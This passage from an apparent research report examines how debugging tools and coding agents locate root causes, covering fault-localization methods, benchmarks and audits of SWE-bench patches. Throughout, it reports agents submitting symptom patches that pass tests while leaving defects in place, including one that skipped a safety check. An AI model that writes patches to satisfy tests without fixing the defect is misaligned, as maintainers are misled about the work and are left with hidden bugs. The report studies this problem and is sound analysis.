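
The physician Richard Cook explains in *How Complex Systems Fail* that hospitals and power stations have many layers of defence, so a disaster usually requires several small faults to coincide. He therefore considers it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause, and thinks the habit reflects a social need to blame something specific. Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009) applied Cook's argument to running websites.

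Cook's description of an accident has the same form as the equation for the scheduler crash, with several conditions joined by "and". The critics' claim that failures have several causes is therefore consistent with the formal theory. The critics are also right that the working definition has a built-in stopping rule, because it covers only code the maintainers control. It stops at the loader, the last item on the list that a patch can change, but a postmortem could reasonably continue to the missing tests.

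Their argument is weaker against asking an agent for the root cause of an ordinary bug. An agent can rerun the program repeatedly, whereas investigators can't rerun an outage with the same tired engineer and the same traffic. The documentation often shows which function was wrong, and nobody is punished for the answer. Cook also says that fixes at the end of the causal chain do little to prevent further accidents and tend to make the system more complicated, which is a reason to distrust symptom patches. Kitchen Soap concedes that even the five whys can usefully start people thinking.

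### When a guard is the right patch

Sometimes the right patch is downstream of the defect. In his slides, Zeller accepts a workaround when the programmer can't change the defective code, when changing it is too risky, or when the real problem is a design flaw, but he says the programmer should mark the workaround as temporary. If the scheduler is crashing every night and forty other programs share the loader, a guard in the scheduler may be the responsible choice until someone can test a change to the loader.

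A defect in someone else's library is a more permanent reason to fix a failure somewhere other than its origin. An agent that edits the library's source to reach the "true" origin makes the same mistake that led Böhme and colleagues to reject seven patches.

A guard can also be worth having in addition to the root-cause fix, as one more of Cook's layers of defence. It should then make the problem visible. In the scheduler, that would mean replacing "or 0" with an explicit error:

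```python
if timeout is None:
    raise ValueError("no time limit was loaded")
return start + timeout
```

With Patch B, this code should never raise the error. If someone later adds a setting that the loader can't read, the error message will show the problem, whereas "or 0" would make jobs time out immediately with no explanation.

Adding a guard can fix the root cause, as when a function is supposed to reject bad input but lacks the check to do so. Reviewers in Wang and colleagues' study classed 248 patches as root-cause fixes, and the most common type, with 85 cases, was a bounds check. A training reward that penalized every new "if" would therefore discourage many good repairs.

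An agent that leaves a defect in place should tell the maintainers. If it adds a guard in the scheduler, for example, it should report that load_timeout still returns None for settings without a unit and that retry.py will still crash on them. It should also explain why it didn't change the loader and when the guard can be removed. A reviewer can then decide whether to accept the workaround, rather than seeing a closed issue and assuming that the loader works.

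### What an agent can be trained towards

A single line designated as the correct place for a fix is a poor training target. In the study by Böhme and colleagues, nearly a third of the patches changed none of the statements in the agreed diagnosis. Successful agent patches for the same bug also often edit different lines.

A testable diagnosis is more promising. Zeller, in *Scientific Debugging*, defines a diagnosis as a theory that explains the programmer's past observations and predicts future ones. The prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* applies this by having the agent predict which inputs will fail, and run them, before it edits anything. An agent that understands the loader bug can predict that "45" will crash, that "45s" will work, and that the retry module would also fail on "45", while an agent that knows only that the time limit is sometimes None can't predict which settings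 cause this. A program can check these predictions without a reference location or a judge's opinion of how convincing the explanation sounds.

We can judge the patch by its behaviour, using the comparison from Diallo and colleagues. The new program should be correct on every tested input that the old one handled correctly, and it should also handle the inputs that failed for the same reason. This comparison accepts either repair of the list-adding program and rejects "or 0".

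None of this works when nobody has decided what the program should do. Before using a bug for training, a lab could ask several engineers to diagnose it independently. If they disagree because the requirements are unclear, the lab can specify the intended behaviour, accept more than one answer, or leave the bug out.

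## Whether machines can trace a failure to its source

When maintainers agree on what a program should do, they can search for the code that fails to do it. Researchers were automating that search long before language models could read code. Their tools can narrow a large program to a few suspicious places, but they are worse at telling a defect from the code where its effects appear. Today's coding agents share some of that weakness.

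### Counting which tests run each line

Spectrum-based localization needs only a test suite and a record of which code each test ran. Code that runs mostly in failing tests gets a high suspicion score. One widely used formula, Ochiai, comes from biology:

score = e_f / sqrt((e_f + n_f)(e_f + e_p))

Here e_f is the number of failing tests that run the code, n_f is the number of failing tests that don't, and e_p is the number of passing tests that run it. The score combines the share of failing tests that run the code with the share of tests running the code that fail. It reaches 1 when every failing test runs the code and no passing test does.

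Suppose the settings project from the earlier example has ten tests. Seven check that the loader converts settings with a unit, and an eighth computes a deadline for "30s". These eight pass. The last two compute deadlines for "30" and "45", and both crash. All ten tests run the loader, but only three run the scheduler line that adds the time limit to the starting time.

| Code | e_f | n_f | e_p | Score |
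|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 / sqrt(2 × 10) = 0.45 |
| Crashing line in the scheduler | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 / sqrt(2 × 3) = 0.82 |

The scheduler, where the symptom appears, ranks well above the loader, which contains the cause. The two failing tests run both, so their order depends only on how many passing tests run each one, and every setting the loader reads correctly lowers its score. The loader would rank first only if the project had at least eight more passing tests that gave the scheduler a number directly.

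Scoring single lines helps a little. The loader's check for "m" runs in the two failing tests and in any test of a setting in minutes, so it scores 0.58 if there are four tests of that kind. But the defect is a missing case, so it has no line for a test to run.

*Towards Better Graph Neural Network-based Fault Localization Through Enhanced Code Representation* (2024) calls such formulas "rigid" and describes a move towards neural networks. These networks can learn better weights than a fixed formula, but they still learn from the same records of which tests ran which code.

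### Experimenting on a failing run

Counting shows that a piece of code and a failure tend to occur together, while delta debugging tests for causes by experiment. It starts with an input that makes the program fail, removes part of it and runs the program again. If the program still fails, the tool keeps the smaller input. If not, it tries removing other parts, then smaller ones, until removing any single remaining piece makes the failure disappear. Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt used this method in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002) to reduce an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to a single line.

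A second version compares a failing input with a passing one and narrows down the difference. For the settings bug, "30" fails and "30s" passes, so it would report the missing "s". That may help the user, but it doesn't show the maintainers which code to change.

Zeller's cause-effect chains apply the same search to the program's variables:

1. Run the program with "30s" and with "30", and pause both runs at the same point.
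2. List the variables whose values differ.
3. Copy half of the differing values from the failing run into the passing run, and let that run continue.
4. If it now crashes, search within that half. Otherwise, try the other half or smaller groups, until only one small difference remains.
5. Repeat the search at earlier and later points.

Before the loader runs, changing the text from "30s" to "30" is enough to cause the crash. After the loader has finished, changing the text has no effect, but copying None into the time limit crashes a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The cause moved from the text to the time limit while the loader ran. *Locating Causes of Program Failures* (Cleve and Zeller, 2005) proposed looking for defects at the moments when the cause moves from one variable to another.

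This method points to the loader much more strongly than Ochiai does. But it also points to a second moment, when the scheduler turns the None into a crash, and choosing between the two still requires the documentation.

In the compiler crash that Zeller studied, the chain of causes began with "+ 1.0" in the program being compiled. This added a node to the compiler's internal tree, and a later step turned part of the tree into a loop, which crashed the compiler.

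However, the experiments require a passing run that closely resembles the failing one, an automatic way to recognise the failure, and the ability to change a program's memory while it runs. Mixing values from two runs can also create a state that no real run would reach, and a crash from that state may be unrelated to the original bug.

### Experimenting on the code

Mutation-based localization leaves the variables alone and makes small changes to the code, such as reversing a condition or deleting part of a sum. Each changed copy of the program is called a mutant. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Ask the Mutants*, reasoned that changing a faulty line is more likely to make failing tests pass, whereas changing a correct line is more likely to break passing ones. A simple version of their score for one mutant is:

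score = share of failing tests that now pass − share of passing tests that now fail

The full method weights the two shares and averages the scores of all the mutants of a line.

One mutant of the settings program deletes the time limit from the scheduler's sum, leaving "return start". This stops both failing tests from crashing and breaks only one of the eight passing tests, which expects a deadline of 130 for "30s", so the mutant scores 2/2 − 1/8 = 0.88. Another mutant reverses the loader's check for "s", so the loader reads "30" as 3. This also prevents both crashes, but it breaks all eight passing tests, so the mutant scores 2/2 − 8/8 = 0.

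Mutation-based localization also ranks the symptom above the cause here, because the two failing tests check only that the program doesn't crash. Deleting the time limit has the same effect on "30" as Patch A, which treated None as 0. If the tests required deadlines of 130 and 145, neither mutant would pass and the scheduler would lose its advantage. The method therefore has the same weakness as a reward based on tests. It also takes far more computation than counting, since each of thousands of mutants needs its own test runs.

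### What programmers did with ranked lists

Researchers usually score a fault localizer by how far down its list of suspicious lines the faulty line appears. This assumes that a programmer reads the list in order and recognises the defect on reaching it. Chris Parnin and Alessandro Orso tested both assumptions in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011) by asking 34 graduate students to debug a Tetris game and an XML parser, with and without a tool that ranked suspicious lines.

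The tool helped the stronger programmers finish the easier task faster, but it gave no clear benefit on the harder one. Participants jumped between entries in the ranked list instead of reading down it, often looking for names that matched their own theory of the bug. When Parnin and Orso moved the faulty line up or down the ranking, the results barely changed.

Participants often failed to recognise the defect when they saw it. After first opening the faulty line, they spent an average of about ten more minutes investigating. They needed values, context and an explanation of how the failure happened, and a ranked list provides none of these.

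The study was small, and its participants were students working on short programs. A language model can also read through a hundred suspicious lines, where a person might lose patience, but it still has to recognise the defect among them.

### How language models search a project

An agent working on a bug report often has no failing test to work from, so localizers built on language models start from the text of the report. *GraphLocator* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs. Agentless follows a fixed sequence from files to functions. LocAgent represents the project as a graph of files, classes and functions, linked by relations such as function calls. The model searches this graph by keyword and follows the links. CoSIL also follows calls between functions, but has the model discard branches that look irrelevant. OrcaLoca schedules its search steps by priority (*One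 Tool Is Enough*, 2025).

Liu and colleagues object that these systems look for code related to the report, when the cause may be in code the report doesn't mention. GraphLocator first finds the functions that match the reported symptoms. It then builds a second graph, in which each node is a possible part of the problem and each arrow means that one part may cause another. The model estimates a probability for each arrow. At each step, GraphLocator picks the part most likely to explain others and gives the model the neighbouring code to check for possible causes.

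The priority of a possible cause x is

Ψ(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − ψ(x, y)),

where ψ(x, y) is the model's estimate that x causes y, and the product covers every y that x might explain. Suppose the model thinks that a None from the loader explains the scheduler crash with probability 0.9 and a crash in the retry module with probability 0.8. The priority is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. A theory that explains only the scheduler crash, also with probability 0.9, stays at 0.9. The formula therefore favours causes that account for several symptoms, which is often what separates a defect from a symptom.

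GraphLocator traced a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, from separability_matrix, the function named in the bug report, through the handling of nested models to the defect in the function _cstack. The probabilities are still guesses by a language model. The method doesn't change the program to see whether the failure goes away, and Liu and colleagues describe the links as hypothesised causes.

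Researchers tested the designs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 300 issues from SWE-bench. The correct answer for each issue was the code that its reference patch changed.

| Method | Issues where it found the edited file | Issues where it found every edited function | Share of named functions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLocator | 89% | 71% | 21% |
| CoSIL | 82% | 59% | 16% |
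| LocAgent | 84% | 58% | 5% |
| Agentless | 80% | 38% | 19% |

Every method was much better at finding the right files than the right functions. As *RepoNav* (2026) points out, an agent that has opened the right file still has to choose among the functions inside it. The low figures in the last column mean that even GraphLocator named about four wrong functions for each right one.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each cause was from its symptom by counting the links in the project graph between the code named in the report and the most distant function that needed changing. When the report named every function that needed changing, GraphLocator found 96% of them. All the methods did worse as the distance grew. In the settings program, the distance would be two if one function called both the loader and the scheduler.

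### How much of the relevant code agents find

General coding agents have since caught up with many of the specialised localizers. In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of system 848 issues from 203 projects and asked each system for the five most relevant regions of code. To build the answer key, they took issues that strong agents had solved at least twice and recorded the lines that every successful run had read. A language model then added a few important passages that only some runs had read, and the researchers checked every region by hand.

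All the agents and specialised localizers in this table used GPT-5.4. BM25, a standard keyword search, is there for comparison.

| System | Relevant files found | Relevant lines found | Share of returned lines that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 15% | 60% |
| Codex | 65% | 19% | 52% |
| LocAgent | 54% | 19% | 64% |
| CoSIL | 54% | 79% | 58% |
| OrcaLoca | 13% | 3% | 30% |
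| BM25 | 8% | 2% | 6% |

The five general agents that Zhang and colleagues tested found between 14% and 19% of the relevant lines. The answer key covers the code that successful agents read, which is much more than the defect. It averages 1,578 lines per issue, so even an ideal answer of 500 lines would have covered only 58%. For the scheduler crash, an answer that pointed only to the loader's missing case would be an excellent diagnosis but score badly on line coverage. The low scores are therefore better evidence that agents return a narrow selection of code than that they misjudge the cause. Zhang and colleagues also found that these scores track repair success, a link examined in the section on whether knowing the cause improves the repair.

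*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) bases its answer key on developers' judgement. For each of 1,136 issues, they started from the reference patch and marked the code someone would need to read to write it. They checked their markings by giving GPT-5 only that code and testing whether it could produce a passing patch. On a 500-issue subset, GPT-5 working through a simple command line found 68% of the marked files and 61% of the marked lines, but only 30% of the lines it gathered were relevant. Four other agents, more elaborate but using the same model, generally did no better.

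Agents also often read relevant code but did not rely on it for the final patch. This loss was 18% for GPT-5 and 44% for Devstral 2, an open model from the French company Mistral.

*CONTEXTBENCH* checked whether different fixes for the same bug depend on the same code. For 82 issues, the researchers took two equivalent patches and marked the relevant code separately for each. The two sets overlapped by 95% on average. Engineers may repair a bug in different places, but they seem to need much the same code to understand it. Relevant code is therefore a more stable standard for grading than edited lines, though a less specific one.

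Results on well-known projects may overstate how well agents find defects. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) rewrote the projects in SWE-bench Verified so that they behaved the same but looked different. Success rates fell by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents also took more steps, and more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the project and locating code. Some of their apparent skill probably came from familiarity with the original projects.

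### Diagnosing an outage

Tests of outage diagnosis measure more directly whether an agent can separate causes from symptoms. Each of the 59 tasks in Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) contains a snapshot of a failing system, including its alerts, logs and a map of its components. The systems run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. The agent has up to 100 turns to examine the snapshot and must then list the smallest set of components responsible for the outage.

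An agent that misses any real cause scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the share of its listed components that are real causes, so it can't do well by listing everything that looks broken. If one component is responsible, naming it alone scores 1, and naming it with one symptom scores 0.5.

In two tasks, the cause of the failure was outside the program's code. In one, users saw errors on a website's front end because a network rule blocked its traffic. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes the other, in which seven alerts for high error rates went off because someone had taken servers offline for maintenance.

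When the benchmark launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first at 56%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview. Longer investigations didn't reliably help. In the launch results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM say models that investigate too long tend to add symptoms, or causes too far upstream.

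The answer key sets how far back an agent should trace a failure, and an agent loses points for tracing it further. Some of the outages come from tools that break systems on purpose. An agent that correctly names the broken component loses points if it also names the tool, even though the tool did cause the outage. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect disagreement over where to stop.

Finding the cause of an outage also differs from finding the cause of a bug in a program. A prompt in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) tells a model to treat a component as a root cause only if the model can identify what changed, when it changed and how that explains the symptoms. This makes sense for a system that worked an hour ago. For the scheduler crash, it could lead the model to the user's settings file, which had changed, instead of the loader, which may not have changed in years. A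 good score on outages is therefore only indirect evidence that an agent can find a defect that has always been there.

### Finding the file and explaining the failure

An agent can correctly name settings.py as the source of the scheduler crash and still wrongly believe that the loader can't read "30s", or that the documentation requires a unit. To explain the failure, it has to say why the loader returns None for "30" and why that is wrong.

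Daxerer and colleagues' finding that frontier models can locate nearly all faults in short programs by reading them therefore only partly answers whether machines can trace a failure to its source. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, tests explanation more directly. It includes 124 questions about real projects, of which 37 ask for the root cause of some behaviour. In one example, a user of the load-testing tool k6 is puzzled by strange timing measurements. The agent has to explore the project, run the software and write an explanation. A judge model then checks the answer against an average of about ten requirements, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them.

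A question about SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, shows how demanding it is to trace a failure to its source. The agent had to explain why replies sometimes reached the wrong user. This happened because two contacts could share a reply address, and the program used whichever contact the database returned first. For a complete answer, the agent had to identify this cause, show several replies to one address going to different users, and observe what happened when no contact matched.

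GPT-5.4 reproduced the reported fault by setting up a database, creating two contacts with the same address and showing a reply going to the wrong person. It failed the task because it never tried an address with no match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause in the code but traced only one reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the code without reproducing the problem. Both of them also failed, though some of the three models came much closer than others to a full explanation.

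In the original tests, GPT-5.4 successfully answered 41% of all 124 questions and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 40%. GPT-5.5 reached 45% on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard in May 2026, and by August the top score on Mercor's *SWE Atlas* page was 53%. These figures combine root-cause questions with questions about design, security and other subjects.

The strict pass rule also lowers scores considerably. If an agent met each of ten requirements 92% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass only about 43% of the questions. An agent can therefore score near 50% even when its answers are mostly right.

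Raghavendra and colleagues found that the leading models failed for different reasons. GPT models usually ran experiments but left out part of the answer. Claude models most often failed (46%) because they gave no evidence from a running program. In those cases, they explained the code when the question asked them to observe what it did. Some of those explanations may have been correct, but a reader would have had to take them on trust.

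## How often passing patches for ordinary bugs leave the defect in place

An agent that can't explain a failure can still write a patch that passes the tests. Most studies of these patches count all the wrong ones together, including those that corrected the defect but broke something else. For agents from 2024, estimates of the share of passing patches that were wrong range from about a tenth to nearly a third, and only some of those were symptom patches. The next section covers audits of security patches.

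### Repair programs that deleted features

This problem is older than coding agents. GenProg, an early automatic repair system, made small changes to a program's code and searched for a version that passed every test. In 2012, its developers reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, AE and RSRepair. Most of the patches gave wrong outputs even on the inputs in the test suite, but errors in the software that evaluated them had let them pass.

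Most of the patches that passed did so by removing functionality. Qi and colleagues report in their conference slides that 14 of GenProg's 18 plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion, as were 22 of 27 for AE and 8 of 10 for RSRepair. GenProg produced correct patches for only 2 of the 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, and it did as well as the other three. The equivalent in the settings program is the mutant with the time limit deleted from the scheduler's sum.

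*Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) reports that when Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed the errors in these patches and ran GenProg again, it found no patches. Long and Rinard (2016) help explain why in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*. In the two later systems they studied, the set of patches a system could try usually contained at most one correct patch for a bug. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common.

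GenProg searched for any patch that passed tests it could run, whereas a modern agent on SWE-bench reads a bug report and never sees the tests that will score it. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, therefore warn that the older findings may not carry over. But training on test results partly recreates GenProg's situation, because the hidden tests then determine which behaviors training reinforces.

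### Three audits of SWE-bench patches

The main audits of SWE-bench patches all examined agents from 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that were written by the coding agent SWE-agent, running GPT-4, and had passed all their tests. Three researchers independently compared each patch with the maintainers' own and then discussed their disagreements. They judged that 78 of the patches (31%) were wrong in ways the tests had missed.

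Another 82 patches fixed issues whose description or comments already contained the solution. A copied solution may be correct, so these patches don't help measure how common symptom patches are, but they do affect the study's best-known result, a fall in the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. The lower score excludes 195 patches. Only 78 of them were wrong, while 82 had leaked solutions and 35 had logs that didn't confirm a pass. Among the 169 patches for issues without a leaked solution, however, the share of wrong patches rises to 46%.

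In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model read the issue and the project and write additional tests, for about $1.60 per task. They ran the new tests on both the agent's patch and the maintainers' patch, and two of the researchers reviewed every case where the results differed. One task concerned Seaborn, a charting library, where a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The maintainers dropped every data point that lacked either its x or its y value. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists ended up with different lengths. The agent's patch passed the original test because that test only covered points that lacked both values.

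Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 tasks with inadequate tests even in the hand-screened SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong. They also repaired the program that reads test results from SWE-bench's logs. It had misread some test names, and the repair exposed 79 wrong patches. After both corrections, the leading agent lost 7 of its 275 solved tasks and the runner-up lost 3 of 271. The losses were small, but the method only catches errors that one of the available tests triggers.

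Wang, Pradel and Liu first ran the project test files that SWE-bench leaves out. Of 877 patches from three agents that had passed SWE-bench's own tests, 68 (7.8%) failed these additional tests. One of the failing patches changed how Django encodes session data, so that Django's existing decoding function couldn't read it.

They then built PatchDiff, which searches for differences in behavior between the agent's patch and the maintainers' patch that the developers' tests don't cover. It gives a language model both patches and examples of how existing tests reach the changed code, and asks it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the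 other 51. Extrapolating from this sample and adding the patches that only the developers' tests had caught, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

### How many of the wrong patches treated a symptom

These totals combine different kinds of errors, which have different implications for training. An incomplete fix handles only some of the failing inputs. A regression breaks something that used to work, possibly after correcting the original defect. The other two audits sorted wrong patches by type, but Yu, Zhu and colleagues didn't.

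| Type of error | *SWE-Bench+*: 251 passing patches | PatchDiff: 77 patches that behaved differently | Does the defect remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 6 | At least partly |
| Change in a different file or function from the maintainers' | 9 | not counted | Possibly |
| Regression | not counted | 11 | Sometimes |
| Other incorrect code | 32 | 2 | Unclear |
| Harmful change unrelated to the issue | not counted | 3 | Usually not |

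Neither audit has a category for symptom patches, so they can end up in another one, as one of PatchDiff's regressions shows. SymPy, the symbolic mathematics library, normally simplifies an expression as soon as a program creates it, but users can turn this off. With simplification off, creating an ordinary point crashed with a message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The check for imaginary coordinates calls the function im, which returns the imaginary part of a number. Without simplification, im returned something that Python treats as true, whatever the number, so the check rejected every point.

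An agent called CodeStory made the program skip its check for imaginary coordinates whenever simplification was off. This stopped the crash but let users create points with coordinates that really were imaginary. The maintainers kept the check and changed it to reject a coordinate only if its imaginary part is definitely not zero. Wang, Pradel and Liu say CodeStory's patch failed to locate and fix the bug, but they count it as a regression because it did what the issue asked and broke an existing safeguard. It is a symptom patch under this report's working definition.

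The two studies suggest that roughly 2% to 18% of passing patches are symptom patches. If the incomplete fixes in PatchDiff's sample were the only symptom patches, the figure would be about 2%. If every regression were one too, including those that only the developers' tests caught, it would be about 9%. In *SWE-Bench+*, the incomplete fixes and the changes made in other places add up to 18%, but that study examined a weaker agent, and its reviewers could call a patch incomplete without a test to show the difference. The true figure could fall outside this range, since two thirds of the PatchDiff sample remained undecided.

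Nine patches in *SWE-Bench+* changed different files or functions from the maintainers' fix. *SWE-Bench+* reports no such patches among the 112 that passed in SWE-bench Verified. A different location doesn't show that a patch treats only a symptom, because a good repair can also differ from the maintainers' in this way. A symptom patch can also be in the right file, as CodeStory's was.

Counting only passing patches also leaves out symptom patches that failed the tests. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) examined 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified that at least one of three tools had failed to solve. It lists "evasive repair" among the flawed repair strategies. Agents may therefore try to avoid the defect more often than the audits of passing patches suggest.

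### When the auditors reject a good patch

One objection to these audits is that they treat the maintainers' patch as the standard and may reject valid alternatives. The example of an incorrect patch in *SWE-Bench+* supports this. The task was to let programs go through one of Django's ordered sets backwards. The set stores its items as dictionary keys. The maintainers reversed the dictionary, and the agent reversed the dictionary's keys. Aleithan and colleagues write that the two produce entirely different outputs. But reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so patches that match this description would return the same items in the same order.

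This shows that comparing code by eye is error-prone, even with three reviewers. It doesn't discredit the whole study, whose reviewers accepted 76 patches that differed from the maintainers' and another 15 that they considered more thorough.

The objection applies less to PatchDiff because the researchers put patches they couldn't judge in a separate category. In one of these cases, saving a Matplotlib chart to a file crashed because the chart's canvas can't be saved. An agent's patch left the canvas out when saving and set it to None on loading. With the maintainers' patch, the canvas was still available after loading. The issue didn't specify whether it should be, so either behaviour might be acceptable. The 11% estimate counts all patches in this category as correct, so it is fairly conservative.

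Benchmark tests can also reject valid patches. In OpenAI's audit of 138 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% had tests that required specific implementation details, and another 18.8% had tests for features that the task description didn't mention. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the description, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails.

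Rejected correct patches can offset accepted wrong ones in a benchmark score, but they don't change how many of the accepted patches are wrong, which is what audits of passing patches measure. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so its figures are weak evidence about the tests on easier tasks. When METR had maintainers review a small set of patches that failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, they found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues.

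### The benchmarks in 2026

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Some of the tests are faulty, and models have been trained on some of the answers. Given a short hint about one Django task, GPT-5.2 reproduced the maintainers' exact code change. On another, its reasoning included the detail that Django had added a certain parameter in about version 4.1, which the tests required but the task description didn't ask for.

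Memorised answers also make SWE-bench Verified a poor test of how often a model writes symptom patches. A model that has memorised the maintainers' repair can produce a root-cause fix without tracing the bug to its cause, but may still add a guard that only suppresses the symptom when the bug is unfamiliar. A low rate of symptom patches on these tasks would therefore be only weak evidence of how the model handles other bugs.

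OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because of several flaws. The one most relevant to root causes is that some tasks have tests that check too little of the requested behaviour, so incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI had AI agents and software engineers review the tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. The agents' review, which a researcher checked, found this flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, and the engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4%. These percentages don't measure how often passing patches are incomplete, because a task with weak tests may still receive mostly correct patches.

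In May 2026, the data company Datacurve estimated how often SWE-bench Pro's tests accept wrong patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it ran ten configurations of frontier models three times on each of 30 random tasks from the benchmark and had a language model judge whether the patches solved the problem. The tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. These figures are more recent than those from the SWE-bench audits, but Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, for which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. It also didn't separate symptom patches from other wrong patches.

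### What maintainers would merge

METR's reviewers applied a stricter standard than any of these tests. The reviewers, four maintainers from three Python projects, assessed 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They would have merged about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, after an adjustment for how strictly they judged human-written patches.

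The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. The result was similar when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so objections to finishing touches don't explain most of the gap.

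The Decoder reported that many of the rejections were for fundamental functional errors, where agents failed to fix the underlying problem. METR's closest category is "core functionality", which covers patches that contain bugs or don't correctly resolve the issue. This includes both guards that hide the defect and sound repairs with a small mistake. METR attributes most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to better code quality, which may have little to do with finding causes.

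The share of symptom patches among passing patches is therefore probably well below one half, although reviewers may also have accepted some without noticing. The reviewers worked without the automatic checks that their projects normally run. The agents were also limited to one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. If a reviewer had asked why a value was None, an agent that had only added a guard might well have traced the problem to the loader.

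### Fixes that follow a merge

If agents leave more defects behind, their merged work should need more repairs later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents, dating from December 2024 to July 2025, with 5,044 by people. The researchers looked for later pull requests in the same project that were labeled as fixes, were merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. They then used a language model to judge whether each one corrected the earlier change. When one of the researchers checked the model's results, 90% of the fixes it had identified were genuine.

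In the period covered by both groups, 3.68% of the agents' pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About 70% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent.

The study doesn't classify the fixes by why they were needed. The pull requests include new features as well as bug repairs, and a follow-up might correct a typo, a regression or a symptom patch. Agents and people may also have worked on different kinds of task, and comparing them within the same project doesn't remove that difference. Review may matter too, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

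The method is also likely to miss many symptom patches. Suppose a project merges Patch A, which adds "or 0" to scheduler.py, and a maintainer later repairs the loader in settings.py. The two changes share no file, so the study wouldn't link them unless the maintainer also removed the "or 0". It would also miss the repair if nobody noticed the early timeouts for more than a month. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that symptom patches are rare, and the higher odds for agents are weak evidence that agents write more of them.

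### A fix at the source that was still wrong

Most of the examples so far involve a guard placed too far downstream, but agents can also edit the code where an error originates and still get the repair wrong. An engineer reported such a case in 2026 on the website of the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. The engineer gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine bug reports from Kubernetes, which has millions of lines of code. The model worked on each bug, with a five-minute limit, in three setups that differed in how it could search the code. The engineer then graded its patches against contributors' open pull requests for the same bugs.

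In one bug, two operations could overlap while Kubernetes was attaching storage, and one of them would get an error because something it tried to create already existed. The contributors' fix returned this error unchanged to the function that requested the operation, and made that function tolerate this particular error. In all three setups, the agent instead suppressed the error where it arose. The engineer called the result "functionally similar, but architecturally wrong", because the calling function could no longer detect the error and handle it.

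An instruction to trace the problem back to its earliest point and fix it there would not have prevented this mistake. The error message was accurate, and the function that produced it was right to report it. The caller needed to change because it treated a harmless error as serious. In the settings program, an agent could similarly make the loader return 0 for any text it doesn't recognise. This would stop the None at its source and prevent both crashes, but a job with the setting "30" would still time out immediately. A reward for editing the loader would count this patch as a success.

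The agents also tended to stop too early. One agent corrected a piece of sorting code but missed another with the same fault. On the storage bug, two of the setups found a partial fix already in the code and didn't look for the other change needed.

Nine bugs and one grader are too few to show how common these mistakes are. The engineer compared code instead of running the benchmark-style tests, and acknowledged that an open pull request may not be the only correct solution or the final one. Still, on two bugs whose reports named the file, the function and the expected behaviour, the agent scored highly in all three setups. Some of its other errors may therefore have come from not knowing what the maintainers intended, which an agent can't always learn by reading more code.

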